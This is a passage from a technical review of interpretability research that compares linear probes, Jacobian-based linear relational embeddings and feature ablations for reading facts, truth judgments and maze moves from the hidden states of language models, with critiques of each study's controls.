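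They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each relation, they selected the features with the largest probe weights (256 out of 32,768 in Llama 3.1 8B), then either injected them into unrelated word pairs or removed them from related pairs. In the table of results for Llama, the third column is the net share of unrelated pairs that the probe switched to the relation, and the fourth is the share of related pairs that it stopped classifying correctly.

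| Relation | Best probe accuracy | Switched by injection | Lost by removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 98% | 79% | 62% |
| Hyponyms | 84% | 75% | 41% |
| Hypernyms | 75% | 69% | 35% |
| Synonyms | 74% | 66% | 24% |

The effects were much weaker in GPT-2 and Pythia-70M. Diera and Scherp conclude that Llama encodes hypernymy redundantly, because injecting hypernymy features works well but removing them often leaves the relation detectable. Hyponymy seems to depend on a smaller set of features.

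The "answer" in these experiments is the probe's, and the paper explicitly makes no claim of an effect on the model's predictions. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of features, so changing the features with the largest weights is almost bound to change it. The score doesn't depend on Llama's later layers. Changing random sets of features had less than a tenth of the effect, but random features also have smaller weights, so this control adds little evidence. The experiment shows how the probe's evidence is spread over features, which is relevant to claim (a), but it doesn't test claim (c).

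In their probing experiments, reversing the word order and swapping the labels accordingly lowered accuracy by 7–9 points for hypernyms and by 24–29 points for hyponyms across the three models. The probes therefore detect the direction of the relation imperfectly, and may partly respond to whether two words are related without distinguishing which is more general.

### Dormant directions and side effects

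An edit along a direction can change the model's answer even if the model does not normally use that direction. Makelov and colleagues made this argument in 2023 and called the problem an "interpretability illusion". Suppose trumpeters are at (1, 0) and guitarists at (−1, 0). The later layers ignore the first coordinate and get the instrument from another position. They would respond to the second coordinate, but it is zero for every real musician. Replacing a guitarist's value along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with a trumpeter's moves the state from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model may well answer "trumpet". The edit uses the first coordinate to tell the musicians apart and the second to change the answer, but the model normally uses neither.

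This problem directly affects derivative methods. A Jacobian measures how the output would respond to a change, whether or not real subjects ever differ in that way. In the example, it would assign all the weight to the dormant second coordinate, and edits made with the inverted map would move the activation along that coordinate.

The oracle helps here because replacing the guitarist's state with a trumpeter's would change only the first coordinate and leave the answer unchanged. An LRE edit that succeeds where the oracle fails is therefore a warning sign. The close match between the two in GPT-J is reassuring, because it means that real differences between subjects are enough to change the answer at the layers where the edits work. Comparing the vectors Δs and s′ − s would be a more direct test, since two edits can have the same success rate but change the state differently.

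How much a dormant direction weakens an explanation depends on what one wants from the explanation. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) show in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov et al.'s definition.

The oracle replaces everything about Miles Davis with everything about Cat Stevens, including his birthplace and nationality, so an edit that imitates it well might do the same. The causality score wouldn't detect this because it checks only the relation that the edit targets. To show that a direction represents the instrument and not the whole person, one would have to ask the edited model where Miles Davis was born. Editing the relation's representation instead of the subject's might avoid some of these side effects. Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024) report in *Locating and Extracting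 Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* that such edits can also control which fact a model recalls.

Failed edits also need careful interpretation, because a model may store the same fact along several directions or at several positions. Editing any one of them may then change nothing, even if the model uses them all. In one of Wang and Reid's experiments, removing a single direction had no effect, but removing ten did.

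## Evidence from running probes and derivatives on the same data

Studies that use only a probe or only a derivative are hard to compare, because they usually also differ in their models, facts and prompts. Several papers have applied both methods to the same data, with mixed results. The derivative does better with eight examples and in a study of false answers, while the probe does better with thousands of examples. Differences in what each method had to predict and how much data it had explain most of this variation.

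### Eight examples for each method

Hernandez and colleagues fitted a least-squares regression to predict the object state o from the subject representation s, using eight examples per relation, the same number as for the LRE. The LRE agreed with GPT-J more often than the regression did in all four categories of relation (factual, commonsense, linguistic and bias). As calculated earlier, a regression on eight examples recovers only a tiny part of the large matrix that maps s to o, so it would have done worse than the LRE even if GPT-J's mapping from s to o were perfectly linear.

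For relations like capitals, the regression is limited even more fundamentally, because its prediction for a new country is always a weighted combination of the object states it was fitted to, with weights that add up to 1. If the eight examples include Paris and Tokyo but not Nairobi, no such combination is likely to have "Nairobi" as its top token. The Jacobian isn't restricted in this way, so it can point towards objects that aren't in the examples.

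The same eight examples also give the two methods very different amounts of information. Eight object states in GPT-J contain about 33,000 numbers, while eight Jacobians contain about 134 million partial derivatives. The LRE also benefits from the slope factor β, which Hernandez and colleagues tuned on the model.

The result is therefore best explained by the small sample. It shows that differentiating the model is a better choice than regression when only a handful of examples are available. It gives no reason to think that the regression relied on information the model doesn't use, or that GPT-J's computation is nonlinear.

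### Thousands of sentences against five

Valer and colleagues found the opposite when they compared an LRE with KL-RP, their probe trained on the model's answer probabilities. They used the four questions described earlier, about a sentence's language, tense, subjectivity and truth. KL-RP had about 6,500 to 8,000 training sentences per question, whereas the LRE averaged the derivatives from only five.

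On Llama-3.1-8B, the LRE's F1 score against the model's answers was at most about 0.5 for language, tense and subjectivity, compared with 0.98, 0.95 and 0.88 for KL-RP. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B and the truth results for Llama. Its last column gives the slope factor that worked best for the LRE.

| Question | Model | F1, KL-RP | F1, LRE | KL divergence, KL-RP | KL divergence, LRE | Best β |
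|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Gemma | 0.62 | 0.48 | 2.19 | 0.45 | 5.0 |
| Tense | Gemma | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 2.5 |
| Subjectivity | Gemma | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| Truth | Gemma | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 3.5 |
| Truth | Llama | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

Truth is the only question on which the LRE does about as well as the probe. On Gemma it is slightly ahead on F1 and well ahead on divergence, which is impressive for a map built from five sentences. (Gemma's subjectivity scores are also close, but both are near the 0.50 of a probe trained on scrambled data.)

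#### Different prompts

The two methods needed different prompts, so each column of the table compares a map with a different set of model answers. This matters most for Gemma on language. The LRE's F1 was 0.48 against Gemma's answers but 0.01 against the sentences' true languages, so Gemma must have been wrong most of the time under the LRE's prompt. Valer and colleagues found a strong bias towards "Arabic" and "Swahili". A model that keeps repeating two answers is easy to imitate, which probably explains why the LRE's divergence is much lower than KL-RP's in that row.

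The prompts may also have helped the LRE on truth. Its answers matched the true labels with an F1 of 0.80, while Gemma's own answers under KL-RP's prompt reached 0.70. Under the LRE's prompt, Gemma may have classified the statements more accurately or given less extreme probabilities. The divergence of 0.10 is hard to interpret without knowing how well a constant guess would match Gemma's answers under that prompt.

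#### Tuning and running time

The LRE's performance also depended on its settings. Valer and colleagues tried values of β from 0.5 to 5 and used a tenth of the data to choose the best one for each model and question. In five of the eight cases, the best value was at the edge of this range, so a wider search might have improved the result. The best β was inside the range for both truth maps, which were the ones that worked.

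Valer and colleagues also tuned the LRE's rank, up to a maximum of 100. In the original method, the rank affects only edits, but they chose it by its effect on F1, so here it evidently affected the predictions. For language and tense in Llama, the best rank was the maximum, so the LRE may have lost directions it needed.

Computing an LRE took about 30 minutes per relation for a single layer, so covering all 32 layers of Llama would have taken 16 hours. Testing KL-RP at every layer took about 40 minutes. The difference in speed is a good practical reason to prefer the probe for a sweep over layers, but it doesn't show which map better describes the model.

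#### Does the number of examples explain the reversal?

The number of examples probably explains why the trained map does so much better here than in GPT-J. Fitting KL-RP is also easier than fitting the regression, since three tenses require only two directions in the hidden state rather than a whole matrix.

Sample size doesn't explain why the LRE did badly. Hernandez and colleagues found that most LREs stop improving after about five examples, so thousands more would probably have changed little. The number of possible answers doesn't explain it either, since subjectivity and truth each have two.

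A better explanation may be that the model gets most of these answers from other words in the sentence. The probe and the LRE both use the hidden state at the end of the sentence, but when the model answers a question, its attention heads can attend to every word. Almost any word reveals a sentence's language, and a single verb in the middle may reveal its tense. The final state can therefore contain enough information for the probe but have little influence on the answer. The derivative of the answer with respect to that state would then be small, which would also explain why β kept reaching its upper limit.

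Truth differs from the other questions. This may be because the model can't judge "The capital city of Laos is Vienna" until it has read "Vienna", which makes the end of the sentence a natural place to store the judgment. Valer and colleagues instead suggest that the model may separate true from false statements more clearly than it separates the answers to the other questions. Replacing only the final state of a French sentence with that of a German one would help decide between these explanations. If the model still answers "French", it is using information from other positions.

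Valer and colleagues conclude that the LRE misses linear properties that KL-RP detects. That is correct for claim (a), but the LRE was designed to test claim (b), that the model's own computation is close to linear. To measure the effect of sample size directly, one would train KL-RP on five, 50 and 500 sentences, use the same prompt for both methods, and try larger values of β.

### True answers behind false ones

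*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* compares a probe with the Jacobian lens on Minerva-7B, a model trained on roughly equal amounts of Italian and English text. The paper tested 25 facts, each in five kinds of misleading prompt, and Minerva repeated the falsehood in 29 of the 125 cases. Eighteen of these were questions that took the falsehood for granted, such as "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?"

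For each error, the paper checked whether the true answer, here "Paris", was among the lens's ten highest-ranked words in layers 19–29 of the 32-layer model, and did the same for the logit lens. The probe was a logistic regression trained on 640 prompts about 64 other facts, half with a false premise and half with a true one. The last column gives each method's false alarm rate on 20 prompts with true premises.

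| Readout | Detected, out of 29 errors | False alarms, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens, layers 19–29 | 25 | not reported |
| Logit lens, layers 19–29 | 21 | not reported |
| Probe at layer 28 | 14 | 5 |
| Probe at layer 10, its best layer | 18 | 4 |

The lens's lead over the probe at layer 28 is statistically significant (p = 0.013), but its leads over the probe at layer 10 (p = 0.12) and over the logit lens (p = 0.125) are not. The effective sample is also smaller than the number of errors, because several errors can involve the same fact.

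More importantly, the methods had different tasks. The probe had to decide whether a premise was false, while the lens only had to place a word the researchers had already chosen in the top ten at any of several layers. A prompt about France might put "Paris" in the top ten whether or not the model is tracking the mistake. The lens's equivalent of a false alarm would be a related but wrong answer, such as "Lyon", in the top ten. Without a control for this, the result of 25 against 14 is weak evidence about whether a derivative or a trained probe is better at reading the same information.

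#### Removing the directions

The paper also reran Minerva with several directions removed from the hidden states in layers 19–29 at every position. It used the 25 prompts on which the lens had found the true answer. The table shows how often Minerva then answered correctly.

| Direction removed | Correct answers restored, out of 25 | Outputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| False answer, from the Jacobian lens | 11 | 22 |
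| True answer, from the Jacobian lens | 0 | 12 |
| Unrelated word, from the Jacobian lens | 0 | 3 |
| Random direction | 0 | 7 |
| Direction used by the probe | 0 | 3 |

The controls make it unlikely that the 11 corrections came from simply disturbing the model. The lens wasn't needed to find the direction, though. Removing the false answer's unembedding vector, which requires no derivative, restored the true answer in 12 cases, compared with 13 for the lens direction. (An automatic check produced these two counts. Human annotators accepted 11 of the lens's cases.)

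Part of the effect may come from blocking a particular word. In the paper, removing the true answer's direction on 116 prompts that Minerva had answered correctly made the answer disappear in 99 of them. One response about the Mona Lisa kept the sentence but had "Italian painter" in place of the painter's name. If the wrong answer "London" is blocked in the same way and "Paris" is the next candidate, the model will give the correct answer.

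The paper interprets the probe's result of zero corrected answers as a fundamental dissociation between information that a probe can decode and information that the model uses. This experiment can't support that conclusion. The probe detects false premises, so removing its direction should make the model worse at noticing them, if it has any effect. There is no reason to expect the removal to correct an answer that is already wrong, so the result would be zero whether or not Minerva uses the direction.

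A fair test would remove the probe's direction on prompts where Minerva resists the falsehood and check whether the model then accepts it. The edit should also cover the layers around layer 10, where the probe works best, because the model may have finished using the information by layer 19. For now, the disagreement between the probe and the lens looks mostly like a measurement artefact. This study hasn't shown that Minerva contains information about false premises that it doesn't use, though that may well be true.

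### Features ranked by probe weight and by gradient

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe and a derivative feature by feature. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions incorrectly with "True" or "False", and took the hidden state after layer 20, just before the answer. An existing truth probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly in these states (AUROC 0.98, where 0.5 is chance).

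They used a sparse autoencoder to write each hidden state approximately as a sum of features,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is its activation. They ranked the 16,384 features in two ways:

- by probe weight, the size of w·d_i, where w is the probe's direction;
- by gradient, the average size of ∂M/∂f_i, where M is the score for "True" minus the score for "False".

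Since f_i affects the hidden state h only through d_i, ∂M/∂f_i equals the dot product of d_i with ∇M, the gradient of M with respect to h. The rankings therefore compare the probe's direction with the model's derivative, using the features as a common set of directions.

The two rankings overlapped only weakly. Their top-16 lists shared two features, compared with 0.02 expected by chance, and their top-200 lists shared 22, compared with 2.4 expected by chance. The rank correlation was 0.10.

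Tiwari and colleagues then removed 16 features at a time by subtracting their contributions from the hidden state. The table shows how often this changed the model's answer and how much it shifted the probe's score relative to its original size.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by probe weight and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
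| Highest by probe weight | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The answers stayed valid, so the edits did not simply break the model. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that a probe's weights are not enough to identify the features a model uses. The table supports this, but the gradient did no better. A derivative therefore doesn't necessarily identify those features either, even though it comes from the model's own computation.

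#### Why neither ranking works well

Both rankings ignore how active each feature is. To first order, removing feature i changes M by −f_i × ∂M/∂f_i. Removing a feature with a gradient of 3 and an activation of 0.1 therefore lowers M by about 0.3, while removing one with a gradient of 1 and an activation of 2 lowers it by about 2. The gradient ranking would put them in the wrong order. Averaging the size of the gradient also ignores its sign, so the ranking can favour a set of features whose effects partly cancel.

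The set in the first row of the table, chosen using both probe weight and activation, flipped almost three times as many answers as the set chosen by probe weight alone. The comparison lacks a set chosen by gradient times activation, which would show whether accounting for activation also improves selection by derivative, and whether the probe and derivative rankings then overlap more.

How Tiwari and colleagues obtained the probe's direction is another reason to expect little overlap. They regressed the hidden states on whether each statement was true and whether it was negated, which gives a displacement. A gradient is a readout, and as explained earlier, a displacement and a readout can point in very different directions even when they describe the same feature.

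The choice of probe matters too. Tiwari and colleagues considered logistic regression, but its most important features depended heavily on the regularisation. With stronger regularisation, training accuracy stayed at 98% or above, but the overlap between the probe's top 30 features and those of the unregularised probe fell from 0.62 to 0.07. Overlap here is the number of features in both lists divided by the number of distinct features across the two.

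#### What the edits show about the truth direction

Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction has some influence on the model. But most answers stayed the same, even though the direction separates true from false almost perfectly. Either the model also represents this information elsewhere, or it doesn't use much of what the probe detects when it answers.

Tiwari and colleagues argue that the 16 features high in both rankings account for two-thirds of the direction's effect, because removing them changed 12.1% of the answers. The last column of the table casts doubt on this, since removing them shifted the probe's score by only about 5%. Most of their effect on the answer therefore probably comes from parts of the hidden state that the probe doesn't measure. To show that the two edits work in the same way, one would have to check that they change the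 same answers.

The advantage of the shared features was also smaller on new data. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, editing the shared features changed 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for an equally large set that ranked high only by probe weight. In a separate test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changes were from "True" to "False", so the edit mainly biased the model towards answering "False" and didn't make it more honest.

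The weak overlap is largely a measurement artefact. The study still offers some evidence that the model encodes information it doesn't use, because the features with the largest probe weights shifted the probe's score three times as much as the shared features but changed half as many answers. These results all come from one layer of one model.

### Using the lens to choose where to probe

A derivative can also show where to apply a probe. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B navigating small mazes. At each step the model wrote out its reasoning and then chose UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT. The researchers wanted to use a hidden state from the middle of the reasoning to predict which move the model would make if it had to answer immediately.

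They defined the "loudness" of a hidden state as the logarithm of the total probability that the Jacobian lens gives to a list of several hundred words about direction. Computing loudness requires no labels or trained probe. They averaged loudness over the reasoning to choose a layer, then selected the 20 loudest tokens in each piece of reasoning for GPT-OSS and the 60 loudest for Qwen.

The cleanest test uses probes trained on random tokens, because loudness then doesn't influence the training data. The table shows their balanced accuracy, which gives each move equal weight, on three sets of tokens from new reasoning. Random guessing would score 25%.

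| Model | Loudest by Jacobian lens | Loudest by logit lens | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.1% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 43.2% | 42.1% | 34.7% |

The loudest tokens are often direction words, and any probe could read the answer from them. Dimofte and colleagues therefore removed all direction words and the two tokens on either side of each. Accuracy still rose with loudness. Many of the loudest remaining tokens came from coordinates, as when the model traced a path from (1,7) to (2,7) without naming the direction.

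Two further tests support the finding. Loudness for words about the contents of the maze did not predict how well the probes could read the move, so loud tokens are not just informative in general. The pattern also held for whether the goal was to the left or right of the agent, a label that doesn't come from the model's output. In GPT-OSS, a linear probe trained on loud tokens was 60% accurate on the quietest tenth of tokens and 91% accurate on the loudest tenth, with chance at 50%.

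Loudness was less useful for choosing a layer. In GPT-OSS, the loudest layer was 15, where a linear probe reached 80.0% on loud tokens, but the best layer was 17, with 81.8%. Choosing a middle layer would have worked about as well.

#### The right place but the wrong answer

The lens and the probe point to the same layers as the place where the move is readable, but only the probe reliably identifies the move from those hidden states. When Dimofte and colleagues predicted whichever of the four moves the lens ranked highest, accuracy at the layers where the lens signal was strongest was only 26.6% for GPT-OSS and 33.2% for Qwen.

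This is partly because loudness adds up the probabilities of "left", "right" and all the other direction words, so it measures whether movement is relevant at all. Averaging cancels effects that vary between contexts, so it may preserve information about whether movement is relevant better than information about which direction is meant. Dimofte and colleagues estimated the lens from the models' own reasoning about mazes rather than from general text, so even an average over one kind of task seems to lose the distinction between directions.

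A simpler problem is that the lens gives some words high scores regardless of the hidden state. In layers 11–16 of GPT-OSS, it ranked DOWN first among the four moves at 73–88% of positions. A trained probe learns a constant term that can correct this, but the lens has none. Subtracting each word's average score would be an easy correction to try. If the lens then predicted the moves well, the disagreement would have been a measurement artefact. If not, the average derivative probably lacks the directions that distinguish the moves.

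Another possible confound is the stage of the reasoning. As a model approaches a decision, it may mention directions more often, and its move may also become easier to decode. Comparing loud and quiet tokens at the same stage would control for this. Dimofte and colleagues make no causal claim. Testing whether the model uses the information at the loud tokens or gets its move from elsewhere in the reasoning would require edits at those tokens.

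## Evidence from comparing many relations

On OLMo-3-7B, a model with public training data, an LRE gives the same answer as the model for 87.5% of country capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. Researchers have proposed several explanations. The model's state for a country may already point towards its capital before anyone asks for it. The training data may mention countries and their capitals together more often than people and their fathers. Or the difference may come from the number of possible answers, since the dataset has 24 capitals and nearly a thousand fathers.

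### The spread in OLMo-3-7B

Rohweder and colleagues built LREs for the 28 relations in Hernandez and colleagues' dataset whose subjects are named entities, such as people, countries and companies. The table shows eleven of these relations, with dataset sizes from Christ and colleagues. The last column comes from the entity lens, explained below.

| Relation | Subjects | Subjects per answer | Faithfulness | Typical rank of the answer in the entity lens |
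|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a country | 24 | 1.7 | 1.00 | 17 |
| Sport of an athlete | 318 | 63.6 | 0.95 | 17 |
| Continent of a landmark | 947 | 189.4 | 0.92 | 270 |
| Largest city of a country | 24 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 6 |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 7 |
| Band of a lead singer | 21 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 31 |
| University of a person | 91 | 1.3 | 0.59 | 24,000 |
| Constellation of a star | 362 | 11.7 | 0.47 | 3,200 |
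| Currency of a country | 30 | 1.3 | 0.40 | 31,000 |
| Father of a person | 991 | 1.0 | 0.07 | 5,100 |
| CEO of a company | 298 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 32,000 |

The score for capitals is less reliable than it looks. It represents 21 correct answers for 24 countries, including the eight in the prompt and the eight used to build the map. For fathers, the 16 subjects used in these ways are a tiny share of the total. Rohweder and colleagues also tried 36 combinations of layer and slope factor for each relation and chose the best one using subjects that count towards the final score. This favours relations with few subjects, where a lucky setting can add several points. The gap between capitals and fathers is still real, since Hernandez and colleagues found almost the same scores in GPT-J, 0.88 for capitals and 0.07 for fathers, when they tested subjects they had not used to build the maps.

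### Salience and the entity lens

An attribute is salient if the model readily associates it with the subject when the prompt doesn't ask for it. To measure salience, Rohweder and colleagues modified the Jacobian lens, which averages derivatives over unrelated text. Their entity lens averages derivatives over a few entities of the same type, all in the neutral prompt "{} is known for". For a country, the reference entities are other countries. With s_e for the state of the entity of interest, and s_i and J_i for the state and Jacobian of reference entity i, the two variants are

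contrastive lens = mean of J_i(s_e − s_i)

noncontrastive lens = mean of J_i s_e.

The contrastive variant subtracts what the references have in common with the entity, so for Russia it should favour "vodka" and "Kremlin" over "Europe". Neither variant has a constant term, so neither needs a slope factor.

To score a relation, they asked the model the relation's question about each subject and found how highly the entity lens ranked the model's answer. They used layer 17 for every relation. Across the 28 relations, LRE faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.7355 with the contrastive score and 0.7650 with the noncontrastive score. With so few relations, the 95% interval around the first figure is roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

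The lens makes this prediction without the relation, as the paper describes, but scoring the prediction requires the relation, because someone has to ask the relation's question to know which answer to look for.

Several controls left the correlation intact. It was 0.757 after controlling for the average number of subjects per answer, 0.755 after controlling for how common the answer tokens are, and 0.784 after controlling for both. Leaving out one type of subject at a time gave values between 0.70 and 0.80.

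The LRE and the entity lens both use derivatives from the same model, so they could share errors. In a separate check that avoids this problem, Rohweder and colleagues had the model write 90 tokens after "{} is best known for" and after a similar prompt, and recorded how often the right object appeared in either text. A city's country appeared 96% of the time, a country's capital 29%, and a person's father 11%. Over the 14 relations they checked, these rates correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens put the object in its top five. The rates also correlate with LRE faithfulness, at about 0.70 (calculated from the paper's tables). This is good evidence for salience, since the rates are measured without derivatives. There are exceptions, such as the largest city, which appears only 21% of the time but has a faithfulness of 0.92.

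#### Choosing the reference entities

The contrastive lens depends heavily on its references. For 61 French-speaking people, the median rank of "French" was 47 when all eight references spoke other languages, and 665 when all eight spoke French, because the subtraction removed the attribute the lens was supposed to find. The noncontrastive lens gave ranks of 64 and 55, respectively. French speakers may be fine references for reading someone's occupation, so no set is neutral for every relation. Rohweder and colleagues therefore prefer the noncontrastive variant, although its advantage in predicting faithfulness is within the noise.

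#### Other models

The lead over the logit lens is large in OLMo but doesn't hold in every model. The table shows each readout's correlation with faithfulness.

| Model | Contrastive entity lens | Noncontrastive entity lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
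| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The logit lens performs best in GPT-J and Qwen3 8B and about equally well in Mistral. This isn't necessarily evidence against salience, because the logit lens also decodes the subject's state without using information about the relation. But it suggests that the derivative isn't needed to measure salience in some models.

The wording of the neutral prompt also affects the correlation. On Qwen3 8B, the original prompt gave a correlation of 0.34. Rohweder and colleagues noticed that the states at the first position were unusually large and added a line break before the name, which raised the correlation to 0.66. Across the eight prompts they tried, the correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.73. They used the line break for four of the seven models, so the results for those four involved some tuning.

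Geva and colleagues tracked subject enrichment with a related measure, the share of the logit lens's top 50 words that come from Wikipedia text about the subject. This measure did not correlate positively with faithfulness (the correlations were between −0.55 and 0.00). So the particular attribute has to be prominent in the state, and holding a lot of information about the subject isn't enough.

### How often the training data states the fact

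Merullo and colleagues looked for the explanation in the training data. They searched the 2 trillion tokens used to train two earlier OLMo models for about 10,000 names and counted how often subjects and objects appeared in the same training sequence. They then built LREs for 24 factual relations at eight points during training. They measured linearity by causality, the success rate of edits based on the LRE, instead of faithfulness.

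A relation's average co-occurrence count correlated with its causality at 0.82. Counts of the subject or object alone did less well, at 0.66 and 0.59. Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations above these counts:

| Model | Average co-occurrences per subject–object pair |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

The point in training at which a relation passed the threshold made little difference. Relations with enough co-occurrences usually had good LREs as early as 41 billion tokens into training. The smaller model needed more co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

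The low scores for parents are consistent with an effect of frequency. In GPT-J's training data, the name of Will Smith's mother, Caroline Bright, occurs only 48 times, so the two names can't co-occur anywhere near 2,000 times. Stars and their constellations co-occur about 21 times on average in OLMo's data. OLMo-7B still names the right constellation 84% of the time when given five examples, but causality is only 44%. The model can therefore output many correct facts for which this method doesn't find a good linear map.

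Merullo and colleagues also used LRE scores to estimate how often objects occur in a model's training data. They trained a regression on one model's LRE scores and answer probabilities, then applied it to another model. For GPT-J, 65% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% when the regression used only answer probabilities and accuracy. Individual estimates can be far off. Princess Diana occurs 27,094 times, but the regression estimated 5,826 from the fact about Prince William and 131 from the fact about Prince Harry.

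Rohweder and colleagues found weaker correlations between frequency and faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B: 0.46 for co-occurrence, 0.57 for the object's frequency and 0.14 for the subject's. The two studies used different models, relations and types of correlation, and counted names differently. The outcome measure probably also matters, since an edit can succeed even if the LRE alone doesn't give the right answer.

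Frequency and salience may be largely the same explanation. If texts about France often mention Paris, training is likely to make "Paris" prominent in the model's state for France. Rohweder and colleagues didn't control for co-occurrence when they correlated the entity lens with faithfulness, so it's unclear how much the lens explains beyond co-occurrence. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would require training models on altered data. Their correlation fell to 0.42 for commonsense relations, where co-occurrence is a poorer measure of how often texts state the fact.

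### The number of possible answers

A relation with few possible answers can have high faithfulness even if the map extracts little information from the subject. Merullo and colleagues excluded the relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of its landmarks in the dataset are in Antarctica. A map that always answered "Antarctica" would do well on it. The relation between first names and gender has two possible answers, and the LRE's faithfulness on it is 0.53, which may be no better than always giving the same answer.

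Rohweder and colleagues found that the continent and gender relations were more faithful than the entity lens predicted, by 0.24 and 0.29. The father, mother and CEO relations were less faithful than predicted, by 0.38, 0.30 and 0.26. Across relations, the prediction error correlated with the number of subjects per answer (0.60).

Part of this happens because only the top answer counts. Suppose a map gives the right answer a score of 3, and the scores of all wrong answers vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The right answer comes first 99.9% of the time with two candidates, 97% with 24, and 27% with 968, the number of distinct fathers in the dataset. The linear signal is equally strong in all three cases, so low accuracy for fathers is weaker evidence against linearity than the same accuracy for capitals.

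LREs do well on capitals, largest cities and lead singers' bands, which have almost as many answers as subjects, so having a different answer for every subject is not enough to make an LRE fail. These relations are also small and consist mostly of famous subjects, so the dataset can't separate the effect of the number of candidate answers from the effect of fame.

### Flaws in the shared dataset

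All of these studies use the same dataset, so its flaws could produce similar patterns in each of them. The most obvious problem comes from scoring only the first token of each answer. OLMo-3-7B's answer starts with "University" for 54 of the 91 people whose university it has to name. That is 59%, the same as the LRE's faithfulness, so the score may reflect only this shared token. In six of the 47 relations, more than a quarter of the objects share a first token with another object, and in the relation for people's mothers, 61% do.

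Rohweder and colleagues found that tokenisation inflated faithfulness for two of their 28 relations, the birth years and election years of presidents. OLMo's tokenizer puts a separate space token before a year, so the LRE and the model both predicted a space, and faithfulness was 100%. Moving the space into the prompt lowered it to 74% and 79%. Without this correction, their main result, the correlation between the contrastive lens and faithfulness, would have been 0.416 instead of 0.7355.

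Some names also lead the model to the wrong entity. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens lists "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel better. An LRE can't retrieve the actor's occupation from a state that mostly represents the rabbi. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens lists "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control.

These problems may explain why salience predicts individual facts so poorly. Within a relation, the correlation between how highly the lens ranked a subject's answer and how well the LRE did on that subject ranged from −0.40 to 0.66, with a median of 0.24. Rohweder and colleagues attribute the lowest values, which were for universities, occupations and instruments, to ambiguous names and weak first tokens. That is plausible, but nobody has yet repeated the analysis on a cleaned dataset, so salience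 may still separate relations well and facts within a relation badly.

Relations with few examples may also include only easy cases. Rohweder and colleagues tested capitals and largest cities separately, using 22 countries where the two differ. They took nine from the dataset and added 13 that appear less often in text. OLMo-3-7B correctly named both cities for all 22. With a fixed layer and slope factor, the LRE for capitals was right for seven of the nine original countries but only five of the 13 new ones. Some of its wrong answers were cities strongly associated with the country, such as Paris for Morocco and Geneva for Switzerland. A score of 87.5% on 24 mostly well-known countries may therefore not hold for countries in general.

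### Swapping the constant and the subject term

Rohweder and colleagues used the 22 countries to test whether the constant or the subject term βWs specifies the relation in an LRE. For Canada, for example, they added the constant for capitals to the subject term for largest cities. The sum should point to Toronto if the subject term specifies the relation, and to Ottawa if the constant does.

They did the same with the sports and playing positions of 24 athletes. The table shows how often the top token was right for the relation that supplied the constant.

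| Constant from | Own subject term | Paired relation's subject term | Noncontrastive entity lens | Another subject's lens | No subject term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (22) | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest city (22) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Position (24) | 19 | 21 | 18 | 6 | 7 |
| Sport (24) | 22 | 21 | 21 | 3 | 6 |

The constant mostly determines which relation the map computes. The constant for capitals does not produce any country's capital on its own, but combining it with a country's subject term from the largest-city relation can produce that country's capital. The subject term for Canada, for example, seems to carry many facts about Canada at once, and the constant for capitals makes the capital a more likely output.

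The entity lens also works as a subject term, which supports the idea that the relevant information is present before the model processes the relation. But for countries it recovers only about half of what the LRE gets right, and its results vary a lot with the entities used to estimate the constant. For playing positions, it was right for 7 to 20 of the 24 athletes, depending on those entities.

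The paired relations are quite similar, which makes the swap easier. When Rohweder and colleagues took the subject term from a prompt about currencies, six of the 12 correct capitals stayed correct, compared with 11 when they took it from a prompt about largest cities. So the matrix W isn't completely independent of the relation, which matches what de Senneville and colleagues found in vision-language models. Fathers and mothers would make a harder test because the answers are the same kind of thing, but their LREs are too inaccurate to use. Rohweder and colleagues also chose β = 3 after looking at results for many of the same subjects.

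### Relations or broad properties

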